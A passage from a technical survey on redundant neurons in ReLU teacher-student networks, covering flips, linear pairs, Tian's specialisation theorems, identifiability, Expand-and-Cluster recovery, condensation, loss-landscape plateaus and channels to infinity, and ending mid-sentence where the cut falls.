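In the matrix notation of Sareen and colleagues, σ prevented M from mixing the input sums of different neurons. When every input sum is positive, σ changes nothing, and M⁺M = I is enough as long as the new input sums are also positive on the data. On bounded data, large enough biases ensure this. (Depth makes always-active neurons more common, for reasons that belong to a later section.)

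An always-active neuron can also supply the linear function that a flip needs. Over all inputs, this took a linear pair. But if z ≥ −s at every data point, the neuron σ(−z − s) in the pair is off, and we can drop it:

σ(z) = σ(−z) + σ(z + s) − s.

For inputs between −5 and 5, the student σ(−x) + σ(x + 5) − 5 therefore matches the teacher σ(x). At x = 3 it gives 0 + 8 − 5 = 3, and at x = −4 it gives 4 + 1 − 5 = 0. So one surplus neuron is enough to flip any set of true units on bounded data, even if their weight vectors are linearly independent. The previous section's guarantee for one surplus neuron holds only when the student and teacher agree on all inputs.

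### Specialisation when the gradient vanishes

Tian (2020), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, gives conditions under which fitting the data does force student neurons onto the teacher's creases. The student has the teacher's depth and at least as many neurons in each layer, and it learns the teacher's outputs by stochastic gradient descent on the squared error.

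The main assumption concerns the gradient at each sample. With one hidden layer and C outputs, let v_k be the vector of student neuron k's outgoing weights. The gradient that reaches this neuron at input x is

v_k · (g(x) − f(x))

if the neuron is active at x, and zero otherwise. A zero gradient means that, wherever neuron k is active, the student's error is perpendicular to v_k. With a single output and a non-zero outgoing weight, the error itself must be zero there.

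Tian assumes that the gradient is zero on every possible batch, because errors at different samples could cancel in an average over the whole data set. Two batches that differ in one sample then have the same gradient, so all samples contribute equally. Since these contributions add up to zero, each is zero.

In the idealised version, the samples fill an open region around the origin, every true unit's crease crosses that region, and no two true units are "co-linear". A student neuron k *observes* true unit j if k is active at some point of j's crease within the region. Observation matters because a student neuron receives no gradient where it is off, so the condition above does not constrain the error there.

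Tian's first theorem is that if k observes j, and v_k is not perpendicular to j's vector of outgoing weights α_j, then at least one student neuron is aligned with j. The proof uses the kink argument. Wherever k is active, v_k · g(x) − v_k · f(x) is zero, so it cannot bend. True unit j contributes a bend of strength v_k · α_j, and only a student neuron on the same crease can cancel it. The observer k need not be aligned with any true unit.

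The second theorem concerns student neurons that are not aligned with any true unit. Suppose such a neuron has C observers whose outgoing weight vectors are linearly independent. Then the vectors v_i‖w_i‖ sum to zero over all student neurons co-linear with it. If no other student neuron is co-linear with it, its outgoing weights are zero. Tian concludes that unaligned neurons with enough observers contribute nothing in total, and offers this as an explanation of why pruning works.

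### Tian's theorems and opposite neurons

The conclusion about pruning is correct only if "co-linear" means a positive multiple, because the proof factors σ(w·x) out of all the neurons in a group. The lemma behind both theorems also excludes only positive multiples, but its proof starts from a point on one neuron's crease that lies on no other neuron's crease. No such point exists if another neuron's weights are a negative multiple of the first's. The lemma also allows a linear term, so σ(z) − σ(−z) − z = 0 is a counterexample.

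Tian's assumptions do not exclude linear pairs. They forbid co-linear neurons only in the teacher. The three-neuron student from earlier,

6σ(−z) + 6σ(z + 5) − 6σ(−z − 5) − 30,

matches the teacher 6σ(z) everywhere, so its gradient is zero at every sample. Its second neuron observes the true unit, and its first observes the crease of the linear pair. But the only student neuron on the teacher's crease is an opposite, and the linear pair contributes 6(z + 5).

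Both theorems hold if "aligned" and "co-linear" include negative multiples. The first then guarantees a student neuron on the crease, facing either way. The second guarantees that the kinks on every false crease cancel, as they do when two neurons sum to a linear function. But unaligned neurons may still contribute a linear part after their kinks cancel, so the claim that they contribute nothing does not hold.

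The formal definition of alignment also needs a correction. It requires a small sine of the angle between the two incoming weight vectors and a small difference between the biases. Reversing a weight vector leaves the sine unchanged, but an opposite neuron also has a reversed bias. For the true unit σ(x − 1), the definition therefore excludes σ(1 − x), which has the same crease, and includes σ(−x − 1), whose crease is at −1. Reversing the bias along with the weights corrects the definition.

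### From infinite to finite samples

For a finite data set, Tian requires enough samples in a narrow band around each true unit's crease. The observer must be active at a share κ of those samples, and no band in any direction may contain too many of the samples overall. Tian then adds 2d shifted copies of each sample, each moved a small step forward or backward along one of the d input axes.

Let K be the total number of hidden neurons in the teacher and the student. With one hidden layer, the theorem requires on the order of K^(5/2) d² / (εκ) samples before the shifted versions are added. If the gradient at every sample is at most

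(v_k · α_j) ε / (5K^(3/2) √d)

in absolute value, some student neuron is aligned with true unit j to within ε. The shifted versions multiply the number of samples by 2d + 1, so the total grows as d³. If the shifts instead follow the teacher's own weight vectors, the number of original samples grows only as d, and the factor √d disappears from the gradient condition. This requires knowing the teacher, so it mainly shows how much depends on where the samples lie.

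The proof replaces the small ball with three points. If no student neuron is aligned with j, a counting argument finds a sample x that is close to j's crease and farther from every other crease. Some pair of shifted versions, x + e and x − e, then lies on opposite sides of j's crease but on the same side of all the others. If h is the observer's gradient, every linear term cancels in

h(x + e) + h(x − e) − 2h(x),

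and only the bend at j remains. The three gradients therefore cannot all be small.

The integer data contain no such triple near 1.5. Adding the inputs 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 would rule out the two-neuron student above, because the teacher outputs 0, 0 and 0.1 on them while the student outputs 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3.

The permitted gradient is larger for a true unit with large outgoing weights, which suggests that students match such units first. For deeper networks, Tian proves alignment only in the lowest hidden layer. The bound then depends on the number of boundaries that all the layers create in the input space, and this number can grow exponentially with depth.

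### Experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR-10

The bound is far higher than what training needs in practice. For 30 hidden neurons in total, 100 input dimensions and ε = 0.1, K^(5/2)d³/ε is about 49 billion, before including the unspecified constants. Tian's two-layer experiments used 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs and 10,000 training samples.

In one experiment, Tian trained students with 10, 20, 50 and 100 neurons on a teacher with ten, and measured how strongly each student neuron's output correlated with that of its best-matching teacher neuron. Since σ(z) and σ(−z) are never positive at the same input, a high correlation indicates an approximate copy of the teacher neuron rather than a neuron with the opposite weights. Over 32 runs, the student neurons with low correlations had small outgoing weights. A linear pair with a large contribution would have appeared as poorly correlated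 neurons with large outgoing weights, so their absence is some evidence that gradient descent rarely produces such pairs in this setting.

When the teacher had 20 neurons, wider students matched more of its neurons at a correlation above 0.95. Students as wide as the teacher got stuck despite long training, although they had enough neurons to fit it perfectly. When the teacher's outgoing weights varied in size, the students quickly matched the neurons with large weights and took much longer to match those with small weights.

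Tian also trained four-layer students on synthetic data, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 teacher was a trained network with four hidden layers of 64 channels, from which Tian removed the weaker channels. Wider students reached higher correlations in all layers and better accuracy on new images. The theorems cover only the lowest layer, so these results go beyond them, but correlated outputs on images are weaker evidence than matching weights.

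### Close functions with distant weights

A trained student usually matches its teacher only approximately, even on average over all inputs. If two networks compute nearly the same function, must their weights be nearly the same, after allowing for equivalent choices of weights? Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?*, call this property inverse stability. It holds if, for every network Γ and every function g that a network of the same width can compute, some network Φ computes g and satisfies

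(largest difference between the weights of Φ and Γ) ≤ s × (distance between the functions)^α,

with constants s and α that do not depend on Γ or g.

Copies are enough to prevent this. Take the two-neuron network σ(x₁) + σ(x₁) and the function

g(x) = 2σ(x₁) + 0.01σ(x₂).

The gradients of the two functions differ by at most 0.01. But a two-neuron network that computes g must have one crease along x₁ = 0 and another along x₂ = 0. One of the two copies must therefore turn from the direction (1, 0) to the direction (0, 1) or its opposite, which changes its first incoming weight from 1 to 0. If we replace 0.01 with a millionth, the weights still have to change by at least 1, because even a very faint crease requires a neuron in exactly the right direction.

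Berner and colleagues give similar examples for other kinds of redundancy:

- An idle neuron with zero outgoing weight may have large incoming weights, which have to turn before the neuron can contribute a new faint crease.
- Linear pairs whose linear functions add up to zero use up neurons in the same way as copies.
- Flips can be almost free. In one example, three neurons have weighted directions α_j ω_j that add up to (0, 0, 3), although their individual entries are as large as 2k². Flipping all three changes the function by only 3x₃, but the weights have to change by at least k, which can be as large as we like.

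The problem is worse when we compare output values instead of gradients. On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the network kσ(kx₁) − kσ(kx₁ − x₂/k²) never exceeds 1/k in absolute value. As k grows, the network's output approaches zero, but the function becomes steeper in the narrow strip between its two creases, and the weights of any two-neuron network that computes it grow without limit. For this reason, Berner and colleagues measure the distance between functions by the largest difference in gradient.

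Three restrictions restore inverse stability for one-hidden-layer networks without biases. First, each neuron's outgoing weight has the same absolute value as its largest incoming weight, measured by absolute value. Second, no two active neurons are copies. Third, the last two incoming weights of every active neuron are positive. The third restriction puts all the incoming weight vectors in an open half-space, as in the previous section, and so excludes opposites both within a network and between the two networks. The weights then differ by at most 4 times the square root of the gradient distance. For example, if the gradients differ by 0.0001, some network that computes g has weights within 0.04 of the original's. The bound has a square root because balancing gives a neuron of strength 0.0001 incoming and outgoing weights of about 0.01.

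The first two restrictions do not limit which functions the network can compute. The third does, but adding two constant inputs, 1 and −1, and one neuron compensates for this.

The second restriction rules out splits from the start, so a surplus neuron in an exact student must have all its weights at zero. The theorem also requires the gradients to be close everywhere, which a small training loss does not ensure.

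### Checking a network against a given sample

In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) ask when a finite sample locally determines a network's weights. A network is locally identifiable from a sample if every network with sufficiently close weights and the same outputs on the sample is a positive rescaling of it. Stock and Gribonval had given a condition for such a sample to exist. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a way to test whether a particular sample is enough, for networks of any depth.

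The test first fixes the largest outgoing weight of each hidden neuron, which removes the freedom to rescale. It then computes the derivatives of all the outputs on the sample with respect to each remaining weight and bias. If the rank of the resulting matrix equals the number of remaining parameters, the network is locally identifiable. A second condition compares this rank with that of a larger matrix, which describes the active paths through the network. If the two ranks are equal and below the number of remaining parameters, the network is not locally identifiable. The larger matrix can have very many columns, and computing its rank efficiently remains an open problem. The paper contains no experiments.

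A network with d inputs, one layer of m hidden neurons and one output has (d + 1)m + 1 remaining parameters, so the first condition requires at least that many samples. For ten inputs and 50 neurons, this is 551 samples.

The network σ(x − 1) + σ(−x − 1) + 2 needs five samples, and the inputs −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3 are enough. Two samples determine each sloping piece, and the sample at 0 determines the output bias. But a local test cannot detect the flipped version from earlier, σ(1 − x) + σ(x + 1), because its weights are too far from those of the original network.

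The absolute value |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x) shows the reverse. Its weights are identifiable from the whole function, as an earlier section showed, but not from a finite sample unless one sample lies exactly at 0. For small positive ε, the network

σ(x + ε) + σ(−x + ε) − ε

equals |x| except between −ε and ε, so the sample cannot distinguish the two if it has no point there.

A student wider than its teacher can never pass the test if it matches the teacher exactly. As shown earlier, such a student has an inactive neuron or two neurons on the same crease. Inactive neurons and copies always leave some weights free to change. Opposites can shift their biases, as in the |x| example, provided no sample lies on their crease. A pass therefore rules out exact surplus neurons, but a failure does not prove there are any, because the sample may be too small.

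Global identifiability is harder to establish. In *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021) give conditions under which a deep network's function determines all its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. Their theorem requires knowing the function throughout a region with a non-empty interior, which no finite sample provides. They left the finite-sample case for deep networks open.

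## What trained wide networks do

A wide student can fit its teacher's outputs with copies, cancelling groups, flips and linear pairs. On finite data, it can also fit them with creases where the teacher has none. Each run of gradient descent ends at or near one of these solutions. Which one depends on the student's width, the size of its initial weights and how long it is trained.

### Recovering a teacher from wide students

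The most direct evidence comes from Martinelli and colleagues, who trained wide student networks on a teacher's outputs and then tried to infer the teacher's width and weights from the students alone. Their method, Expand-and-Cluster, can succeed only if the trained students contain the teacher's units in a recognisable form, so its success rate tests the claim about extra neurons.

They first built 150 teachers, each with between two and 32 inputs and one hidden layer of two, four or eight neurons. They used the same activation function as Şimşek and colleagues had, the sum of softplus and a sigmoid, which excludes flips. Many of the teachers' creases were parallel and cut the input space into a rough checkerboard. Teachers with random weights would have been much easier to learn.

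Students as wide as the teacher often got stuck during training. For one teacher with four neurons and 16 inputs, only 2 of 1,024 such students reproduced the teacher's function. Training 128 students eight times as wide took the same amount of computation, and 72 of them succeeded.

A student of equal width needs exactly one neuron on each teacher neuron's crease. If two student neurons settle near the same teacher neuron, one has to move to the unmatched one, and the loss may rise on the way. In a wider student, other neurons can still reach the unmatched teacher neuron. This fits the counts by Şimşek and colleagues, in which zero-loss solutions outnumber the places where training can stall if the student has many surplus neurons. In these experiments, students about four times as wide as the teacher came close to zero loss in most tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose teachers had many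 neurons per input. For one teacher with eight neurons and two inputs, the loss was still falling slowly after more than a day of training.

The procedure then compares hidden neurons across the trained students using hierarchical clustering. The clustering starts with each neuron's incoming weight vector in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters with the smallest average distance between them. For ReLU, the distance depends only on the angle between vectors, because rescaling changes their lengths. Joining stops at the level with the most large clusters, where "large" might mean at least eight neurons for ten students.

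The method then drops small clusters and clusters whose vectors point in very different directions, which can happen when several neurons have incoming weights close to zero. Each remaining cluster becomes one neuron. Its incoming weights come from the student with the lowest loss, and its outgoing weights are the sum of that student's outgoing weights in the cluster. A last round of training adjusts the biases and then all the weights.

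The method relies on the true units recurring across students. Every student has to reproduce them, but a cancelling group can lie anywhere, so its position varies between students.

### What the surplus neurons turned out to be

Martinelli and colleagues sort the neurons of a student with near-zero loss into types, most of which earlier sections have described under other names:

| Their name | Neurons in the group | What the group adds to the output |
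|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | copies of a true unit | the true unit's contribution |
| Zero | a cancelling group, or one neuron with zero outgoing weight | nothing |
| Constant | neurons with zero incoming weights | a constant |
| Linear | a linear pair or a larger group of the same kind | a linear function plus a constant |
| Linear duplicate | copies and opposites of the same true unit | the true unit's contribution plus a linear function |
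| Off-bound | a neuron with its crease outside the data | usually a linear function or a constant |

Flips complicate the clustering because one student may contain a copy of a true unit while another contains its opposite. The procedure therefore reverses vectors so that a chosen coordinate is always positive. For tanh, this only requires changing the sign of the outgoing weight as well. For the sigmoid, the biases must also absorb a leftover constant. For ReLU, GELU, SiLU and softplus, the leftover is a linear function of the inputs, which the procedure estimates by linear regression on the difference between the recovered network and the students. The method thus recovers a ReLU neuron's crease but not the side of it on which the neuron is active.

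A ReLU student with 12 neurons, which had learned a four-neuron teacher to a loss of 10⁻¹⁶, shows why this step is necessary. To recover the teacher, Martinelli and colleagues merged a pair of copies, removed neurons with almost no outgoing weight, and replaced neurons whose creases lay outside the data with a linear function. They then merged opposites and flipped the neurons that still faced the wrong way. The leftover linear functions summed to zero.

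So gradient descent can end at a flipped solution, and the strict version of the claim fails for trained ReLU students too. Tian's experiments had suggested otherwise, because the poorly matched neurons in them had small outgoing weights. In a second example, four neurons in a softplus student combine to reproduce one true unit. We can't tell from two examples how common such groups are.

### Where the recovery succeeded and failed

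With students four times as wide as the teacher, Expand-and-Cluster recovered 118 of the 150 synthetic teachers, with errors at the limit of machine precision. It found the right number of neurons in 111 of these and at most four too many in the other seven. Most failures were on teachers with many neurons per input, where the students had not reached a low enough loss.

Martinelli and colleagues also trained teachers with 64 to 256 hidden neurons on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The students learned the teachers' raw output values. This table gives the width of the recovered network divided by the teacher's width:

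| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus plus sigmoid | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| tanh | 1.04 | 1.11 | not reported |
| Sigmoid | 1.08 or 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Softplus | 1.08 or 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| GELU | 1.08 | not reported | not reported |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.01 | not reported | not reported |
| ReLU | 1.12 | not reported | 1.92 |

(Two entries have two values because the paper's main text and appendix differ.)

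Most recovered networks are within about 10% of the teacher's width. The clear failure is ReLU on CIFAR-10, where the recovered network had about 123 neurons instead of 64. It contained close matches for the teacher's neurons, with an average cosine distance of 0.0024, so the problem was in removing the extra neurons. This may be because ReLU networks have more kinds of redundancy than the others in the table.

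The teacher could be recovered using data it was not trained on. One trained on digits could be recovered from its responses to pictures of clothing, although the recovered network had 11% too many neurons. Martinelli and colleagues also tried three standard pruning methods on MNIST, which did worse. None could reach both the teacher's size and a low error, as we would expect if surplus neurons can have large weights.

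### Why neurons gather on a few directions

Copies of neurons form during training because of condensation, in which many neurons turn towards the same few directions. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of this effect to Maennel and colleagues, who described it in 2018 as a quantisation of features, and to Luo and colleagues, who mapped how it depends on the initial weights in 2021.

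*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) gives a general reason to expect condensation. All neurons in a layer obey the same equation of motion, so if that equation has only a few stable points and the layer has many neurons, several must end up at the same point. The overview adds that condensation is not yet fully understood.

For ReLU the equation is simple enough to follow. Write a neuron's incoming weights and bias as a length r times a unit vector u, and append a 1 to each input so that u·x includes the bias. Let

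q(u) = average over the data of (f(x_i) − y_i) σ(u·x_i),

where y_i is the target. A negative q(u) means that the student's output is, on balance, too low where a neuron in direction u is active. Xu and colleagues study networks with one input, for which a single angle θ describes u. Without weight decay, their equations for gradient descent with very small steps are

da/dt = −2rq, dr/dt = −2aq, dθ/dt = −2(a/r) × (slope of q at θ).

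If a = r, the neuron's strength ar grows at the rate −4q × ar, which is exponential growth when q is negative and roughly constant. With q = −1, reaching a strength of 1 takes about 3.5 units of time from 10⁻⁶ and about 6.9 from 10⁻¹². The turning rate does not depend on the strength, so a neuron with tiny initial weights has plenty of time to turn before it contributes much, and smaller weights give it more time. While all the neurons are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so q barely changes and every neuron turns under the same fixed influence.

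Neurons with positive outgoing weights turn towards minima of q, and those with negative outgoing weights turn towards maxima. Xu and colleagues show that q has at most 4n minima and maxima when there are n data points and one input. Four data points therefore give at most 16 directions, whether the network has 20 neurons or 20,000. Small initial weights make training start slowly, because the network fits nothing until the neurons have grown.

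Early condensation can produce copies that match no true unit. For example, suppose the teacher is σ(x₁) + σ(x₂), with standard Gaussian inputs and no biases. At the start of training, −q(u), the average product of the teacher's output and σ(u·x), is 0.66 if u points along either true unit and 0.76 if u points along the diagonal between them. Neurons with positive outgoing weights therefore gather on the diagonal, where their creases match none of the teacher's.

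Students trained on the same data turn towards the same directions early in training, so a direction can recur in every student without belonging to a true unit. A cluster in the previous experiment is therefore good evidence of a true unit only when the loss is already close to zero.

### Large initial weights

With large initial weights, a wide network fits the data before its neurons change direction noticeably, because small changes in many neurons add up to a large change in the output.

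Xu and colleagues make this precise for m neurons whose initial weights have standard deviation m^(−γ), with γ from 1/4 up to but not including 1/2. The fitting time shrinks as 1/m^(1−2γ), up to a logarithmic factor. For γ = 1/4 and 10,000 neurons, 1/m^(1−2γ) is 1/100. The rate at which neurons turn does not grow with m, so their directions hardly change before the network fits the data. Researchers call this the lazy regime. The neurons keep their scattered random directions, and the student fits the data without copies and usually without many inactive neurons.

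Weight decay can cause condensation later in training. Xu and colleagues trained 200 ReLU neurons on four data points from a target function with two units. The error on the data reached its minimum at epoch 447 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the neurons' directions were still spread out. The neurons' strengths levelled off around epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000, the neurons had gathered into tight groups and the learned function was close to the target.

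The penalty keeps the network from fitting the data perfectly, and the small remaining errors keep q from being zero. As the weights shrink, the errors grow, and so does the pull on the neurons' directions. The end state agrees with Wang and colleagues' theorem that neurons with the same activation pattern and sign are copies at every stationary point. Xu and colleagues prove their theorems under assumptions that include activation patterns staying fixed for a while, and they base their case as much on experiments as on proofs.

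A neuron that is off at every data point receives no gradient from the loss, so its direction never changes. Under weight decay its strength shrinks exponentially, and it becomes fully inactive as its output approaches zero on every input. Without weight decay it keeps its initial weights.

### Plateaus made by splitting

In the diagonal example, the gathered neurons grow until they fit the teacher as well as one neuron on the diagonal can. Training may then slow down, because the gradient for the whole group is zero at such a point.

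Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari described this situation in 2000, and *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) restates their result. Duplicating a neuron at a point where the gradient is zero keeps the gradient at zero, however the two copies divide the outgoing weight. If their shares are t and 1 − t, varying t therefore turns one stationary point into a line of them. Whether training can leave the line depends on whether its points are local minima or saddles, which have a downhill direction.

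Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, settle this for most cases when the activation function is smooth, the network has one output and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. The answer depends on a matrix for the neuron that was split, its "inner Hessian":

H = a × sum over the data of (f(x_i) − y_i) σ″(w·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

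To see what it does, move the two copies' incoming weights apart by a small vector δ, to w + (1 − t)δ and w − tδ. The weighted average stays at w, so the first-order effects cancel. To second order, the loss changes by

½ t(1 − t) δᵀHδ.

The sign of t(1 − t) is positive when both copies have a share of the same sign, and negative when one share is negative and the other exceeds 1. Suppose the original network was at a local minimum with non-zero loss. Ding and colleagues prove the following:

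- If δᵀHδ is positive for every non-zero δ, the points with t strictly between 0 and 1 are local minima and all others are saddles.
- If it is always negative, the points with t below 0 or above 1 are local minima, and the rest are saddles.
- If it can have either sign, every point is a saddle.

The result extends to any number of copies. In the first case, all the shares must be positive for the point to be a local minimum. In the second, one must be positive and the rest negative. Splitting a neuron at a saddle always gives saddles. So widening a network usually makes it possible for training to escape a bad local minimum, although not from every point on the line.

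In small networks with one output and no biases, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues found that training ended on such a line, with exact duplicate units, in 10% to 30% of runs. Adding biases almost eliminated the duplicates. At zero loss the errors in the formula are zero, so H is zero too. This is why the loss grows only with the fourth power of the distance when exact copies of a true unit move apart.

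These theorems do not cover ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the crease, where it does not exist. ReLU behaves differently when the data set is finite and no data point lies on the crease. Copies that move only slightly remain active at the same data points, so on the data they act like one neuron with the combined vector a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2. The narrower network could have made the same change with its single neuron. If the narrower network was at a local minimum and the neuron's outgoing weight was not zero, every point on the line is also a local minimum.

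With dense data, even small moves of a neuron's crease cross data points, so the escape reappears. The group of neurons outputs zero along its crease, the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0, while the teacher outputs |x₁|, so the student's output is too low there. If half of the group rotates one way and half the other, the output rises in the narrow wedges next to the crease. This reduces the loss, so the group breaks up.

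### Near-copies that never merge

In some pairs of neurons, the incoming weights converge to each other during training while the outgoing weights go to plus and minus infinity. Together, the two neurons compute a function that two identical neurons cannot. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues call the corresponding regions of the loss landscape channels to infinity, because the loss keeps falling along them, ever more slowly.

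A ReLU example is

100σ(x₁ + 0.01x₂) − 100σ(x₁).

At (3, 2) the pair outputs 302 − 300 = 2, at (3, −5) it outputs 295 − 300 = −5, and at (−3, 2) it outputs 0. The pair outputs x₂ if x₁ is positive and zero otherwise, except in a thin strip near x₁ = 0. Replacing 100 with a million and 0.01 with a millionth makes the strip thinner.

In general, the difference between two nearly equal neurons, multiplied by a large number, approximates a derivative. In the limit the pair computes

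cσ(w·x) + (v·x) σ′(w·x),

where w is the shared incoming vector, c is the sum of the outgoing weights, and v is the limit of half the difference between the outgoing weights times half the difference between the incoming vectors, multiplied by two. The second term is a gated linear unit, a linear function v·x multiplied by a gate. For softplus the gate is a sigmoid. For ReLU it switches from 0 to 1 at the crease, so the limiting function jumps there, which no ReLU network with finite weights can do.

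Such a pair is easily mistaken for a cancelling pair. In the example, the two incoming vectors have a cosine distance of about 0.00005 and the outgoing weights sum to zero. Merging the neurons would delete both and change the output at (3, 2) from 2 to 0.

To find out how often training enters these channels, the researchers trained 4,420 small networks from standard random initial weights, mostly on targets that were not teacher networks of the same kind. They counted a network as in a channel if its weights were very large, two of its incoming vectors had a cosine distance below 0.001, and at least 90% of each late update was in the weights of the channel's neurons. Channels appeared in every data set, more often when the target function was rough, and had losses similar to those of ordinary minima. Some channels involved three or more neurons.

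In practice, the weights stay finite. As the two incoming vectors get closer, the slope along the channel falls as ε³ and the curvature across it grows as 1/ε², where ε is half the distance between them. Gradient descent with a fixed step size stalls once the curvature is too high, and the result looks like an ordinary flat minimum with two similar neurons of opposite sign. Weight decay also stops the drift along the channel.

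The experiments used smooth activation functions. For ReLU with finite data, the loss has kinks where training can get stuck, and the evidence for ReLU is limited to examples with infinitely many data points. A student wide enough to match a ReLU teacher exactly does not need to produce a jump, since the teacher's function is continuous. Channels are therefore mainly a concern in networks that are too narrow for their task, where similar neurons may not be surplus.

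### How quickly copies form

Even when neurons converge to exact copies, they take a long time. A single student neuron at a small angle δ from its true unit has an error proportional to δ over much of the input space, so its mean squared error is proportional to δ². Two student neurons at an angle δ on either side of the true unit can cancel each other's errors except in the thin wedge between their creases. Only a fraction of inputs proportional to δ falls in this wedge, so the loss is proportional to δ³. For δ = 0.01, the two losses are about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, ignoring constant factors. The extra neuron reduces the loss, but it also weakens the gradient that corrects the remaining angle, which slows convergence.

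Zhou and colleagues note this scaling and prove that gradient descent converges despite it. Their setting has Gaussian inputs, absolute values as the activation function and no negative outgoing weights. Once the loss is below a threshold that depends only on the teacher, gradient descent aligns the student neurons' directions with those of the teacher neurons, and the loss after T steps is at most of order 1/T. This rate does not depend on the student's width. But to guarantee getting below the threshold from randomly chosen directions, they require a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

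Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, study ReLU networks trained from small random weights when the target is a single ReLU neuron. The inputs are Gaussian, there are no biases, and all outgoing weights are fixed at 1. A student with one neuron converges exponentially fast. For a student with two or more neurons, they prove upper and lower bounds of order 1/T³ on the loss after T steps.

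Training passes through three phases. The student neurons first turn towards the true unit while they are still small, as in condensation. They then grow until their combined strength nearly matches that of the true unit. In the last phase, their remaining angles to the true unit slowly shrink, and the size of the gradient is at least proportional to L^(2/3), where L is the loss. The loss falls at a rate given by the square of the gradient's size, so dL/dt is at most −C × L^(4/3) for some positive constant C, and the loss falls at least as fast as 1/T³ over training time T. Zhou and colleagues' weaker bound, a gradient at least proportional to L, gives 1/T by the same calculation.

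In this regime, lowering the loss from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² takes about 100 times as long as reaching 10⁻⁶ did. With exponential convergence, the two stages would take about the same time. Since the loss scales as δ³, the angles between the student neurons shrink only as 1/T.

This setting has a single true unit and no negative outgoing weights, so flips are impossible and every student neuron converges towards a copy of that unit. After any finite amount of training, however, the neurons are only near-copies, so a search for surplus neurons in a trained network needs a tolerance that depends on the loss. This incomplete convergence also explains why wide students in the Expand-and-Cluster experiments were slow to reach exactly zero loss, even though they avoided bad minima.

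### From small networks to large models

The largest teachers in these recovery experiments had 256 hidden neurons in one layer. Martinelli and colleagues attribute this limit to the amount of computation required, since the method requires training several students to very low loss.

Low loss is the harder condition to meet in large models. A language model cannot predict its text perfectly, so its loss stays well above zero, where the relation between loss and angle only weakly constrains how closely its neurons have aligned. A large model also has no known teacher, and it may not be wider than its task requires, in which case it has no surplus neurons to explain.

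The algebra of splitting and the shared equation of motion apply to any fully connected layer, so copies, plateaus and channels are possible at any scale, though not necessarily common. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues found channels in networks with up to three hidden layers. They expect channels in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but have not measured how often they occur there. Xu and colleagues trained a transformer on a synthetic task and found that strong weight decay aligned the rows of its query and key matrices, which determine how the model relates positions in its input. This shows that weights can condense in a transformer, but because those rows are not ReLU neurons, it does not show that hidden neurons become copies.

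## Deeper networks have further redundancy

The exact results so far concern networks with one hidden layer, whose inputs can be any numbers. In a deeper network, neurons can still split, idle, cancel and flip within each hidden layer. But every hidden layer after the first takes its inputs from ReLU neurons, so those inputs are never negative. This creates redundancy that a one-hidden-layer network cannot have, some of which occurs without surplus neurons or specially chosen weights.

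### Neurons that never switch off

Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the first hidden layer, and consider the second-layer neuron σ(2y₁ + y₂ + 1). Since y₁ and y₂ are never negative, its input sum is always at least 1 and the ReLU changes nothing. The neuron's crease, at 2y₁ + y₂ = −1, lies outside the range of values the first layer can produce. The neuron is therefore linear for every possible input, and not just on the data like the neurons described in the section on finite data.

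Petzka and colleagues pointed out that an invertible matrix with positive entries can mix two such neurons without changing the network's function. Suppose the second layer has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and the network has two outputs, which are simply h₁ and h₂. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) gives a second version of the same network:

| | h₁ | h₂ | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
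| Original | σ(2y₁ + y₂ + 1) | σ(y₁ + 2y₂ + 1) | h₁ | h₂ |
| Mixed | σ(5y₁ + 4y₂ + 3) | σ(3y₁ + 3y₂ + 2) | h₁ − h₂ | −h₁ + 2h₂ |

At y = (3, 0), the original neurons output 7 and 4, and the mixed ones output 18 and 11. The outgoing weights come from the inverse of the mixing matrix, so the mixed network's outputs are 18 − 11 = 7 and −18 + 2 × 11 = 4, as before.

Neither mixed neuron is a copy or an opposite of an original one, and neither can be removed while the network keeps this layer. The values y = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the output pairs (1, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 3), which do not lie on a line. With only one neuron in the layer, all output pairs would lie on a line, because both outputs would depend on a single number. The situation also persists under small changes to the weights, because positive numbers stay positive, whereas the flips and linear pairs of one-hidden-layer networks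 depended on exact relations between weights.

A two-by-two matrix has four entries, which give four degrees of freedom. Two of these are the usual rescaling of the two neurons, so two are new. The biases add two more, because the output bias can offset any shift in the bias of an always-active neuron. Even a single such neuron therefore has a free bias. For example, 3σ(y₁ + y₂ + 1) equals 3σ(y₁ + y₂ + 2) − 3.

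Weight decay does not remove the freedom to mix the two neurons. If the mixing matrix is a rotation, the sums of the squared incoming and outgoing weights stay the same, so a small rotation changes both neurons' incoming weights without changing the penalty.

### Kinks that later layers hide

In a one-hidden-layer network, a neuron's kink appears in the output unless another neuron on the same hyperplane cancels it. With a second hidden layer, a first-layer kink can also disappear if every second-layer neuron is inactive around it.

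Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give two networks with one input that compute the same function:

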